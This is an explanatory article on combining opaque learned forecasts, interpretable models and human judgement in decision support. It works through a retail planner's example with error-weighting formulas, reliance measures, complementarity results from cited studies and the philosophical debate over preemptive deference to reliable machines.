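# Combining pattern-based machine predictions with explicit models in AI decision support

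## What pattern-based predictions and explicit models are

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a forecast or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Some of these systems use a model whose rule anyone can read, such as a points score or an average of past sales. Others use a model that a computer has fitted to many past cases, and nobody can easily trace how the model gets from its inputs to its answer. Increasingly, a person has both kinds of model as well as their own opinion, and the three disagree. Researchers have compared human judgement with formulas since the 1920s, but they started asking more recently how people use a readable model and an unreadable one together, and how they should.

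Suppose a planner at a handbag company must decide how many of one bag to send to one store next week. Her screen shows two figures. The first is a weighted average of the store's last three weeks of sales. The store sold 18 bags last week, 12 the week before and 10 the week before that. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 14.6, which rounds to 15 bags. The second figure, 30, comes from a model that a computer fitted to sixteen weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. The planner herself would send 20, because the store manager has told her that a rival shop on the same street is about to close. This is private information, meaning relevant information that she has but neither model uses as an input.

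These numbers are illustrative, but the two models are real. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* (Brown) describes them at Tapestry, the company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment there on which model employees would follow, with only one model provided for each decision.

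Brown calls the fitted model "pattern-based rather than hypothesis-driven". A pattern-based prediction is learned from many examples, with no stated rule or hypothesis that a person can follow to the answer. Here, a fitting procedure adjusted a large set of numbers until the outputs came close to past sales, and nobody wrote a rule for how many bags a holiday week adds. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that this kind of optimisation often produces complicated, unintuitive relations between inputs and outputs.

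In an explicit model, someone has written down the variables and the relations between them. Examples include points scores, rule lists, moving averages and sets of physical equations. An explicit model is interpretable if it is small enough for a person to follow from inputs to output. The three-week average is a clear case, since the planner can redo it by hand. A black box is a model whose workings the user cannot see or cannot follow.

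Whether a prediction learned from data is pattern-based depends on what the learning produces. For example, a statistician might use data on last year's students to estimate two weights for forecasting this year's grades. The result is an equation that anyone can read, so the forecast is not pattern-based even though the weights were learned from data.

### Made, shown, followed

People often conflate how a model was made, whether its workings are visible, and whether a person can understand them. They then use "black box" to criticize all three at once, which makes it easy to choose the wrong remedy.

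*Data over dialogue* (2025) sets out Jenna Burrell's distinction between three forms of opacity. The first is intentional concealment, where the owner keeps the model's workings secret. The second is technical illiteracy, where a particular user lacks the training to understand those workings. The third is cognitive mismatch, where the model's mathematics doesn't fit the way people reason, so training would not help much.

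Suppose a vendor sells the handbag company a forecast that multiplies four sales figures by four fixed weights and adds the results, but keeps the weights secret. The model is a black box to the planner, yet it is explicit. If the vendor published the weights, she could follow the model within a minute, and its forecasts wouldn't change. She needs disclosure rather than software that generates explanations. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) makes the same distinction. It says that explanation tools can help with illiteracy and mismatch, while deliberate secrecy is hard to solve and sometimes nobody wants it solved. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that nobody should take claims of technical opacity at face value, because opacity can help decision-makers avoid accountability. This gives a buyer some reason to suspect that a vendor who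 says its model is too complex to explain may be hiding a simple one.

A physics simulation of the weather is the reverse case, explicit but not interpretable. It takes textbook equations for air motion, heat and moisture and steps them forward in time over a grid of points, but no forecaster can work by hand from this morning's observations to the track of a storm on Thursday. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes AI systems that a competent person could understand in principle but not in practice, because they have too many parts. A large simulation fits the same description, and for someone who only reads its output it is, strictly, a black box too. It still has an advantage over a learned model, because an expert who distrusts the storm track can ask which assumption about the sea surface produced it, change that assumption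 and run the simulation again. The expert can also rerun a learned model with different inputs, but it contains no written assumption to change.

| Model | How it came about | Are its workings on show? | Can a person follow them to the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-week sales average | Someone chose the rule | Yes | Yes |
| Published two-variable equation for grades | A statistician fitted two weights to past students | Yes | Yes |
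| Vendor's secret linear formula | Chosen or fitted; the buyer can't tell | No | Yes, once the vendor shows them |
| Physics simulation of the weather | Scientists wrote down equations and approximations | Often | No |
| Learned demand model | A computer fitted it to many past cases | Sometimes | No |

The entries in the last column are simplified. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes understanding a whole model from understanding its individual parts, and both from understanding the algorithm that trained it. Anyone can read each term of a linear formula with five thousand terms, but nobody can hold the whole formula in mind. By the definition above, it is explicit but not interpretable. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes a related distinction for neural networks, between not knowing why a model gives a particular prediction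 and not knowing why training produced that model. The planner mostly has the first problem, while the engineers who built the system have both.

### What the person has on the screen

The same planner could meet these models in at least five arrangements.

1. A black box alone. The screen shows 30 and nothing else.
2. An interpretable model alone. The screen shows 15, with the three sales figures and their weights.
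3. A black box with a post-hoc explanation. The screen shows 30, with a note that the coming holiday added seven bags.
4. Both models side by side. The screen shows 30 and 15, and the planner can check how the 15 came about.
5. A blend that software computes. With equal weights, the screen shows 22.5.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction produced after the fact, more often by other software than by a person. It need not match how the model arrived at the prediction. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* discusses such explanations under the question "what else can the model tell me?", separately from the question of how the model works. The three sales figures beside the 15, with their weights, are the calculation itself. The note about the holiday looks similar but is only a claim about a calculation. Designers can add other aids to any of these screens. *Towards a Science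 of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments in this field, lists the model's past performance and its uncertainty about the case at hand among the aids that researchers have tried.

When the software shows the two forecasts side by side, the planner has to reconcile them herself. Blending them into a single figure of 22.5 does this for her, but it hides the gap between 15 and 30, which is a sign that next week is hard to predict. The blend also leaves out her own estimate of 20 and what she heard about the rival shop, unless somebody asks her for a figure before the software calculates the blend.

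### Measures

Weight of advice is the commonest measure for quantities. The experimenter asks for a first estimate, shows the advice, and asks for a final estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If the planner starts at 20, sees the learned prediction of 30 and enters 24, her weight of advice is 4/10, or 0.4. A value of 0 means she kept her original estimate, and 1 means she adopted the prediction. A value of 1 may be deference, which is adopting an answer because the source is reliable, without judging the question oneself. But she may also have thought hard and been persuaded, and the value alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

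The measure works better with one adviser than with two. Set against the sales average of 15, the same move from 20 to 24 gives 4/(−5), or −0.8, as if the average had led her to move away from it, when she may just have found the learned model more convincing. It also measures only movement, not whether she moved closer to the truth.

Researchers usually measure reliance with questions that have a right answer. Suppose a planner must judge whether each of 100 bags will sell out by Sunday, and the machine is right on 80 and wrong on 20. Overreliance is following the machine when it is wrong. If she follows 12 of the 20 wrong answers, her overreliance is 60%. Underreliance is rejecting the machine when it is right. If she overrules 16 of the 80 correct answers, her underreliance is 20%. These percentages depend on which cases are counted. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI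 Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) also considers the person's first answer. On its definition, she relies appropriately when she was wrong and follows correct advice, or was right and ignores incorrect advice. This count is stricter but also fairer, since a planner who would have made the same mistake unaided was not misled by the machine.

Because there are only two possible answers, her total score follows from the same figures. She is right on the 64 bags where she accepted a correct answer and the 8 where she overruled a wrong one, for a total of 72. Suppose she gets 65 on her own. Then there is augmentation, because she and the machine together do better than she does alone. There is no synergy, because that requires the pair to beat the better of the two working alone, and the machine alone gets 80, a score she would have matched by accepting every answer. There would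 have been synergy if she had accepted only 5 of the machine's errors and overruled only 8 of its correct answers, since the pair would have scored 72 + 15 = 87.

Many papers say "complementarity" for synergy. Ferrario and colleagues write it as a condition on errors, where $L$ is the total error that each party makes on a set of cases:

$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{human}}, L_{\text{AI}})$$

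In the first version of the example, the errors are 28 for the team, 35 for the planner and 20 for the machine, so the team fails the test because it does worse than the machine alone. Ferrario and colleagues consider this test inadequate as a sole standard. One can apply it only after the true answers are known, so it can't help the planner when making the forecast. Two poor forecasters can pass it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It also ignores how large the gain is and how many hours of checking went into it. These are fair objections to relying on one test, but a company whose planners do worse than the software they supervise still has a problem, at least if accuracy is what the company wants from them.

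### Two older results

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways to turn facts about a person into a forecast: a professional's judgment, and a formula or table. His own tally, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, was 16 to 20 studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the professional or better. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) adds that the exception rested on inflated statistics and should have counted as a tie. Many of the formulas were very simple. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess predicted how Illinois parolees would turn out by counting which of 21 factors were favourable or unfavourable for each man. Another study used an equation to forecast college grades from a test score and a high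 school record, while counsellors had both of these plus further tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. The equation's forecasts correlated 0.45 with men's grades and the counsellors' 0.35; for women the two did equally well. Meehl was cautious about generalizing, since nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis. Of the 136 studies in Grove and Meehl's later count, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly equal and 8 favoured the professional. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. In one study from Meehl's book that bears directly on the planner, counsellors who knew the formula's forecast before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the difference was of borderline significance.

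Meehl's comparison leaves open whether combining a model with human judgement might beat both. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, tested this in five business forecasting situations, and the combination of a simple database model and a manager's judgement beat either alone in all five. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09 over the better single source, a gain of 16%. Their rule of thumb was to weight model and manager equally. *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009) tried the rule on a drug company's monthly sales in 37 countries, using a model based only on past sales. The best weight averaged close to one half but varied considerably between experts, and some mixture beat both pure forecasts in 89% of cases. That figure slightly overstates the benefit of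 mixing, because each weight was chosen after the sales were known. *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (2010) examined the experts' adjusted forecasts without further averaging, using drug sales in 35 countries. These forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse, because the experts put too much weight on their own contribution. The two findings are compatible because the experts in the 37-country data had the model's forecast before they made their own, so averaging the two equally halves the expert's adjustment.

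## How much weight each source deserves, in theory

Blattberg and Hoch's rule of equal weights makes sense when the manager and the model are about equally accurate, but the handbag planner's sources may differ widely in accuracy. The weight each source deserves depends on how large its errors usually are and on error correlation, the extent to which two sources tend to err in the same direction on the same cases.

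### Averaging two forecasts

Suppose the planner and the learned model both forecast next week's sales, and neither is too high or too low on average. Let $s_h$ be the spread of her errors (their standard deviation), $s_m$ the spread of the machine's errors, and $r$ the correlation between them. If the machine gets weight $w$ and she gets $1-w$, the average squared error of the blend is

$$w^2 s_m^2 + (1-w)^2 s_h^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\,s_h s_m$$

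Plotted against $w$, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

$$w = \frac{s_h^2 - r\,s_h s_m}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 - 2r\,s_h s_m}$$

Suppose the planner's errors have a spread of 10 bags and the machine's have a spread of 6. If the errors are unrelated ($r = 0$), the machine's weight is 100/136, or 0.74, which is also the ideal weight of advice. The blend then has a spread of 5.1 bags, smaller than either source's, because her errors sometimes cancel the machine's. With her estimate at 20 and the machine's at 30, the best forecast is about 27. When she moved from 20 to 24 in the earlier example, her weight of advice was 0.4. If she did that every week, her final forecasts would have a spread of 6.5, so she would do better to copy the machine, with its spread of 6.

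Now let $r$ be 0.6. The top and bottom of the fraction are both 64, so the machine gets a weight of 1 and her estimate adds nothing. Her weight becomes negative when $r$ exceeds $s_m/s_h$, which is 0.6 here. At $r = 0.8$ the machine gets 1.3 and she gets −0.3, so when her estimate is below the machine's, the best forecast lies above both. The algebra is correct, but it would be rash for a company to stock its shops this way, because the result depends on knowing $r$ precisely.

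Errors correlate when two sources draw on the same evidence. If the planner mostly looks at last month's sales, she will tend to be wrong in the same weeks as a model fitted to those sales. Her news about the rival shop reduces the correlation, because the machine doesn't have it. The correlation can matter more than her accuracy. Blending the machine's forecast with that of a better planner, whose errors have a spread of 8 but correlate 0.6 with the machine's, gives a spread of 5.9. Blending it with the weaker planner's forecast gives 5.1, because her errors are independent of the machine's.

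The same reasoning applies to choosing between adding a person and adding a second machine. Two black boxes with spreads of 6 and errors that correlate 0.5 have a combined spread of 5.2. This is slightly worse than one of them plus the independent planner, even though her errors are much larger than the second machine's. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a statistical model of combining a person and a machine for classification, where each reports an answer and a confidence. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) summarises the model as implying conditions under which a person and a machine together beat a team of several people or several machines. The model's theoretical analysis takes the accuracies and correlations as known, as the formula above does.

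### Adding the explicit model

The planner also has an explicit model, the three-week average. Suppose its errors have a spread of 8 and correlate 0.5 with the black box's, since both models use past sales, while her own errors are independent of both. She can then apply the two-source formula twice, first to the two models and then to their blend and her own forecast. The first step gives the black box a weight of 40/52, or 0.77, and the average 0.23, with a combined spread of 5.8. The second gives the blend 0.75 and the planner 0.25. The final weights are about 0.58 for the black box, 0.17 for the average and 0.25 for the planner. If their forecasts are 30, 15 and 20 bags respectively, the combined forecast is 25 bags.

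Someone who treated all three sources as independent would weight each by one over its squared spread. The black box would get 0.52, the explicit model 0.29 and the planner only 0.19. The planner's share falls because this method counts the past sales twice, once through each model. In a more extreme case, if the company displayed the same black box on two dashboards and she took them for independent sources, her weight would fall from 0.26 to 0.15 even though the second dashboard added no information.

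Double counting reduces accuracy only slightly in the three-source example, raising the true spread of the blend from 5.0 to 5.1. The larger problem is overconfidence, since anyone who assumed the sources were independent would calculate a spread of 4.3 and keep too little spare stock.

The gain from the explicit model, the three-week average, is also small. It reduces the spread from 5.1 to 5.0, and it would deserve no weight if its errors correlated 0.75 with the black box's. Any strong case for showing it to the planner has to rest on something other than its value as a third number to average in.

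### When she has to choose

Averaging doesn't work for a yes-or-no question. If the planner thinks a bag will sell out by Sunday and the machine predicts that it won't, she has to choose either her own forecast or the machine's.

Suppose she is right on 70 bags out of 100 and the machine on 80, with independent errors. Both are right on 56 bags and both wrong on 6. They disagree on the other 38, where the machine is right on 24 and she is right on 14. She could score 80 by always following the machine, so *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats beating the machine as the more interesting test. To pass it, she must pick the right side in more than 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63%. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would give her 75 correct answers in all, 5 fewer than the machine alone.

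Correlated errors raise this threshold and reduce the possible gain. If both were wrong on 15 bags instead of 6, with the same individual scores, they would disagree on only 20. She would have to pick the right side in more than 75% of those, and even if she always did, she would get 85 bags right rather than 94.

Equivalently, she beats the machine if more than half of her overrulings are right, because each right one gains her a bag relative to the machine and each wrong one loses her a bag. If she overruled at random, only 14 in 38 (37%) would be right, so she needs some way of choosing when to overrule.

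Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version. They assume that when the person and the machine agree, the final answer is the one they agree on. Synergy then occurs if and only if two conditions hold when they disagree: the machine is more likely wrong than right in cases where the final answer is the person's, and the person is more likely wrong than right in cases where it is the machine's. If the machine is more accurate than the person overall, the first condition is enough by itself. Individual accuracy matters only through its effect on which of them is right when they disagree.

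They checked the conditions against seven studies in which clinicians answered first, saw the machine's answer and then decided. The last two columns below follow from the counts they report.

| Task | Clinician alone | Machine alone | Clinician with machine | Clinician right, all disagreements | Clinician right when overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 44% | 46% |
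| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 32% | 41% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 52% | 83% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 32% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 43% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 55% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 58% | 79% |

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, and in all three the clinicians were more accurate than the machine to begin with. Campagner and colleagues describe the other four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine erodes people's willingness or ability to correct it. That may be happening, but the counts can be explained without it. When the machine is better, a clinician who overrules it at random is usually wrong, so synergy is harder to achieve even for someone just as alert as before. The gap between the last two columns is a better sign of skill.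 It is over 30 points for spinal X-rays but only 2 for knee scans, where the radiologists could barely tell when to overrule the machine. The two largest gaps come from the only two studies that used real AI systems rather than simulated ones. Perhaps real systems make errors that a doctor can recognise, though the X-ray study had only seven orthopaedists and twelve images.

### Relying the right amount on the wrong cases

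Under the earlier definition, overreliance means following the machine when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues object that this definition judges people by outcomes they could not have known. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person takes the machine's answer, and compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who uses the same information perfectly. Relying more than the ideal is overreliance, and relying less is underreliance.

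Suppose the planner has local news that bears on the bag in 12 of her 38 disagreements with the machine, and she is right on 10 of them. In the other 26 she is right on 4. An ideal decision-maker would side with her on the 12 and with the machine on the 26. Adding the 56 bags that she and the machine both get right, the total would be 56 + 10 + 22 = 88 correct, 8 more than the machine gets alone. The right reliance level is 26/38, or 68%.

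Now suppose the planner also overrules the machine 12 times, but is right only 5 times. She overrules the right number of times but scores 78, below the machine, because she fails to tell the cases apart. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss. A more cautious planner overrules only 6 times and is right 4 times, for a score of 82. The best possible score with 6 overrulings is 84, so she loses 2 bags to poor discrimination. She loses another 4 by relying too much on the machine. A warning to trust the machine less might help the cautious planner but would probably hurt the first one.

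Guo and colleagues note that, in this framework, an explanation of the machine's answer contains only part of the information in the inputs and the answer, so an ideal decision-maker who already has both gains nothing from it. The same is true of an explicit model computed from those inputs. But real planners cannot hold sixteen weeks of sales, promotions and holidays in mind. If an explicit model helps them, it does so by making something in the data easier to notice.

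### Using an explicit model to check the other sources

So an explicit model can also help the planner judge which source is right, because she can check its visible parts even when its forecast is of little use. The average of 15 bags, for example, has inputs of 18, 12 and 10. Suppose she recognises that 8 of last week's 18 went to a single hotel that won't order again. Without that order the average is 11, and if the black box uses the same sales record, its forecast of 30 may be too high as well. In another week, she might see that the average leaves out a holiday that is in the black box's data, and trust the black box's forecast instead.

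Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the prediction. It isn't enough for an explanation to be interpretable or to spell out the machine's reasoning. They say this is why explanations so often fail to produce synergy, and add that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. A person can check a proposed crossword answer against the letters already in the grid, but has to wait until next week to check a forecast of that week's sales.

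The planner therefore cannot carry out a full verification, and redoing the average by hand proves only that the average is 15. But the arithmetic of disagreements shows that she needs only cues good enough to raise the share of her overrulings that are right from 37% to above 50%. The hotel order could be such a cue. This fits the argument of Fok and Weld, who treat the value of an explanation as a matter of degree. A fair test of an explicit model on the screen is therefore whether it improves her choice of when to overrule, rather than whether she finds it clear or likes it.

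### Different sources for different cases

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, study the same problem when cases fall into different types. They assume that the combined error on each type lies somewhere between the person's and the machine's. Under this assumption, they prove that the combination cannot be more accurate overall than both the person and the machine if one is at least as good as the other on every type, if each one's error rate is constant across types, or if the person gives her own judgment the same weight every time.

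The last result doesn't apply to the opening example, where a constant weight of 0.74 gave a smaller spread than either source. Donahue and colleagues assume that a blend is never better than both sources on the same case, but an average can be, because an error of +6 in one source can cancel an error of −6 in the other. Their assumption is right for yes-or-no choices, where the final answer has to match one of the two sources, and for a planner who picks one forecast and ignores the other, but wrong for a planner who averages them.

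Where it holds, there is an exact condition. Let $H$ and $A$ be the average errors of the person and the algorithm, with the algorithm better overall, and let $w$ be the weight on the person, which can vary by type. Let $\delta_h$ and $\delta_a$ be how far each party's error on a type lies above its own average. Synergy occurs if and only if

$$(H - A)\cdot \text{average}(w) < \text{Cov}(w,\ \delta_a - \delta_h)$$

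The covariance on the right is large when the person gets more weight on the types where the algorithm does unusually badly relative to her. In their example, a doctor grading disease severity has an average error of 0.75 and an algorithm 0.5, over two equally common types of patient. The doctor's error is 1.15 on the first type and 0.35 on the second, the algorithm's is 0.2 and 0.8, and the doctor's weight is 0.25 and 0.75. The left side is then 0.125 and the right side 0.175, so the combined error is 0.45, lower than the algorithm's alone. If the doctor's errors are instead 1.0 and 0.5 and the algorithm's 0.35 and 0.65, the averages are unchanged, but the right side falls to 0.10. The same weights still favor whichever of the two is more accurate on each type, but the combined error rises to 0.53, and the doctor would do better to follow the algorithm every time.

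Despite the synergy, patients of the second type did better with the doctor alone, at 0.35, than with the combination, at 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, whenever there is synergy, at least one type of case does no better than with the unaided person.

The planner cannot be sure of finding her best cases from confidence alone, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider parties whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events to which a party gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Any fixed rule that turns these probabilities into yes-or-no answers will in some situations do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always defers to the same party.

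A constructed example with 120 bags shows how following the more confident party can do worse than relying on either one alone. On 90 bags, the planner and the machine are both 90% confident, agree and are right. On 10, both are 60% confident and agree, but they are right on only 2. On another 10, the machine is 90% confident and wrong while the planner is 60% confident and right, and on the last 10 the roles are reversed. Both parties are calibrated, since each is right on 90 of its 100 high-confidence bags and 12 of its 20 low-confidence ones. Each is right on 102 bags alone, but following whoever is more confident gives only 92 right answers, because it picks the wrong side in every disagreement. Checking each party's record separately would not have revealed this problem. According to Peng and colleagues, having one party decide and the other step in only for obvious errors does come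 with a guarantee.

A person can also use intuition for some cases and analysis for others. In *A simple model for mixing intuition and analysis*, Katsikopoulos, Egozcue and Fuentes Garcia model someone choosing between two options who picks the one she recognises, analyses if she recognises both, and guesses if she recognises neither. Some intuition is worth using if its advantage over analysis is larger than the advantage of analysis over guessing. They estimate the best share of intuitive choices at 25% to 53% across synthetic data, tennis forecasts and hospital choices. The model covers one person's methods, so it offers little guidance on how far to trust a machine, but here too the gain comes from using each method where it does well.

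### Showing facts instead of forecasts

If the planner needs a cue, software could point to the facts that matter instead of giving a forecast. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that sees every feature of a case and shows the user a few of them. She can check each fact and add what she knows privately. The difficulty is in how she interprets the selection. A sophisticated user also infers something from what the algorithm left out, while a naive user takes the facts at face value and fills in the rest with her usual expectations.

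One of their examples has two unknown quantities. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm may show only one quantity, but it can convey both through a code by showing the first when the total is odd and the second when it is even. A sophisticated user who knows the code can work out both quantities exactly. A naive user, who doesn't decode anything, has an average squared error of 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the second quantity. Perfect codes are also very hard to compute. Guo and Spiess conclude that designers should generally choose features that work when people take them at face value.

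A true fact can also mislead a naive user. Suppose a bag may have a promotion, a celebrity endorsement or neither next week, all equally likely, and it will in fact have neither. With nothing on the screen, the user gives the promotion and the endorsement a probability of one third each. If the software shows only "no promotion", she raises the probability of an endorsement to one half, and her overall error goes up. Showing both facts would fix this, but if there is room for only one, it is better to show nothing.

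Guo and Spiess tested several selection rules on data from 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, with a simulated naive user who had to estimate each home's price and other characteristics. They scaled the error so that showing nothing gives 1. The best fixed list of ten features that their step-by-step search found gave 0.39. Choosing ten features separately for each home gave 0.16, and showing all 43 gave 0.24. The algorithm that chose features for each home had an advantage no real one would have, because it used the home's actual price. It could not display the price, but it could pick features that steered the user towards the right answer. Its lower error therefore doesn't show that people would do better with less information. The comparison supports choosing facts case by case, but it gives a poor estimate of how much that would help with a forecast, where the software doesn't have the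 answer.

### What the theory assumes

The weighting formula assumes that neither source is biased. If the machine always forecasts 5 bags too many, subtracting 5 corrects this better than any change of weights. The formula also assumes that someone knows the spreads and the correlation. A company can estimate them if it records the planner's forecasts before she sees the machine's, but short records give poor estimates. With sixteen weeks of paired forecasts and an observed correlation of 0.3, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. Over that range, the machine's best weight rises from 0.70 to 1.1.

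Byun and Wilder ask what a person can still achieve when she doesn't know how accurate the machine's signal is. She knows her own accuracy and how often she and the machine agree, which is easy to measure. She wants a rule that never does worse than ignoring the machine, for any machine accuracy she considers possible. This tests augmentation because it compares the result with what the person would achieve alone.

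If the machine's quality were known, any new information in its signal would help her. Without that knowledge, much depends on the errors. A safe rule exists if the machine's signal has at least some minimum positive relation to the truth and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers. If they may be positively correlated, a safe rule of this kind exists only when

$$\gamma < \delta \cdot \frac{\text{variance of her signal due to noise}}{\text{total variance of her signal}}$$

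Here $\delta$ is the smallest covariance she considers possible between the machine's signal and the truth, and $\gamma$ is the largest possible covariance between the two parties' errors. If half the variation in her signal is noise, $\delta$ must be at least twice $\gamma$. As her signal becomes more accurate, the noise fraction shrinks and the test gets stricter. When errors overlap, the case for using a machine of unknown quality therefore depends largely on her own signal being noisy.

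They then measured the overlap between people and two language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. With a plain prompt, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on forecasting questions from the ForecastBench benchmark and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Prompts that asked for contrarian reasoning lowered these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. The second was the only case where any prompt made the correlation negative, and it was also where the safe rule gave its largest improvement, reducing squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

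Some peculiarity in the data may inflate the ForecastBench correlation, because the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. Correcting the human forecasts for systematic error reduced this to 0.154, and adding the language model reduced it at best to 0.153. Nearly all of the possible improvement therefore came from recalibrating the human forecasts, before weighting them against the model's.

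The strongest assumption is that error rates stay constant. Suppose the planner gives the machine its ideal weight of 0.74, and then a change in shoppers' habits doubles the machine's spread from 6 to 12. The blend's spread rises from 5.1 to 9.2, whereas the best new weight, 0.41, would have kept it to 7.7. With equal weights, the blend's spread would have been 5.8 before the change and 7.8 after. Equal weights are not the best choice in either period, but they are reasonable for a planner who expects the machine's accuracy to change and doesn't know when.

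## Should a reliable machine's prediction replace your own reasons?

The weighting formula assumes that the planner should keep using her own forecast, and determines only how much it counts. Supporters of preemptionism reject that assumption. They hold that when a source is reliably better than you at some kind of question, its answer should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them. A preemptionist planner who sees the learned model's forecast of 30 bags expects to sell 30. Her own estimate of 20, and the reasons behind it, have no effect on that figure.

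The idea comes from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Raz argues that the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you will act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Linda Zagzebski extends this from action to belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she says that if I judge conscientiously that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out myself, I should take its belief as a reason that "replaces my other reasons". The authority can be a person, an object or a strategy, according to *Epistemic Authority*, a review of her 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

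### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemptionism has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In this domain, the source is right more often than you are.
2. If you weigh its answer against your own reasons, you will sometimes end up with a different answer from the source's.
3. When that happens, your answer is less likely to be right than the source's.
4. You should form beliefs in the way that makes them most likely to be true.
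5. So you should adopt the source's answer and leave your own reasons out.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) says the argument is especially tempting when applied to machines, because some are very accurate in narrow domains and don't get tired.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which doesn't follow from premise 1. But premise 3 holds in one important case. If a planner and the machine disagree on a yes-or-no question, and she can't tell which disagreements she is right about, she should side with the machine every time.

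For quantities, premise 3 can fail badly. When the planner's errors were independent of the machine's, the best blend of their forecasts had a smaller spread than the machine's alone. So moving from the machine's figure towards the planner's made the result more accurate on average, even though she was a much worse forecaster. Zagzebski's test leaves this out if it compares only believing the authority with working the answer out alone. The planner can also treat the machine's answer as strong evidence and combine it with her own. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, also conclude that preemption is false under reasonable assumptions about reliability.

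Preemption can give the right answer but the wrong degree of confidence. When the planner and the machine agreed about whether a bag would sell out, they were right on 56 bags out of 62, or 90%. A planner who has discarded her own view can't use that agreement, so her confidence stays at the machine's overall accuracy of 80%. The difference matters if she needs to decide how much spare stock to hold. In a related objection, Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that preemption causes particular trouble when the person and the authority already agree.

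In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren agrees with Zagzebski that an authority's belief preempts other reasons, but rejects her use of Raz to explain why believing on authority is rational. He thinks she ignores important differences between authority over action and authority over belief.

### What preemptionists can reply

A preemptionist can concede all this about ideal forecasters but reply that real forecasters can't judge when their own reasons help. Experiments partly support this reply, since people often misjudge when to override a machine. The planner who gave the machine a weight of only 0.4, for example, would have done better to copy its prediction.

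But she has a lot of room for error in choosing the weight. If her errors are independent of the machine's, any weight on her own forecast up to 0.53 beats copying the machine. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, any weight up to 0.36 does. No positive weight helps once the correlation reaches 0.6. The company could also fix her weight at, say, 0.2 and have software compute the blend, so she wouldn't have to judge her own reliability each week. The reply is therefore a better argument against improvising the weight than against combining the forecasts. It is strongest when the company has only a short record and can't rule out a high correlation, or when the question is yes-or-no, since a blend with a fixed weight then always gives the same forecaster's answer when the two disagree.

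Other preemptionists give a different reason for replacement. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, argue that when you learn what an authority believes, you also learn that someone has evaluated your evidence better than you did. This gives you an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop relying on your evidence that isn't itself evidence for the opposite conclusion. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives the example of Fred, who sees widgets that look red and then hears from a colleague that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but Fred can no longer treat their looking red as evidence that they are.

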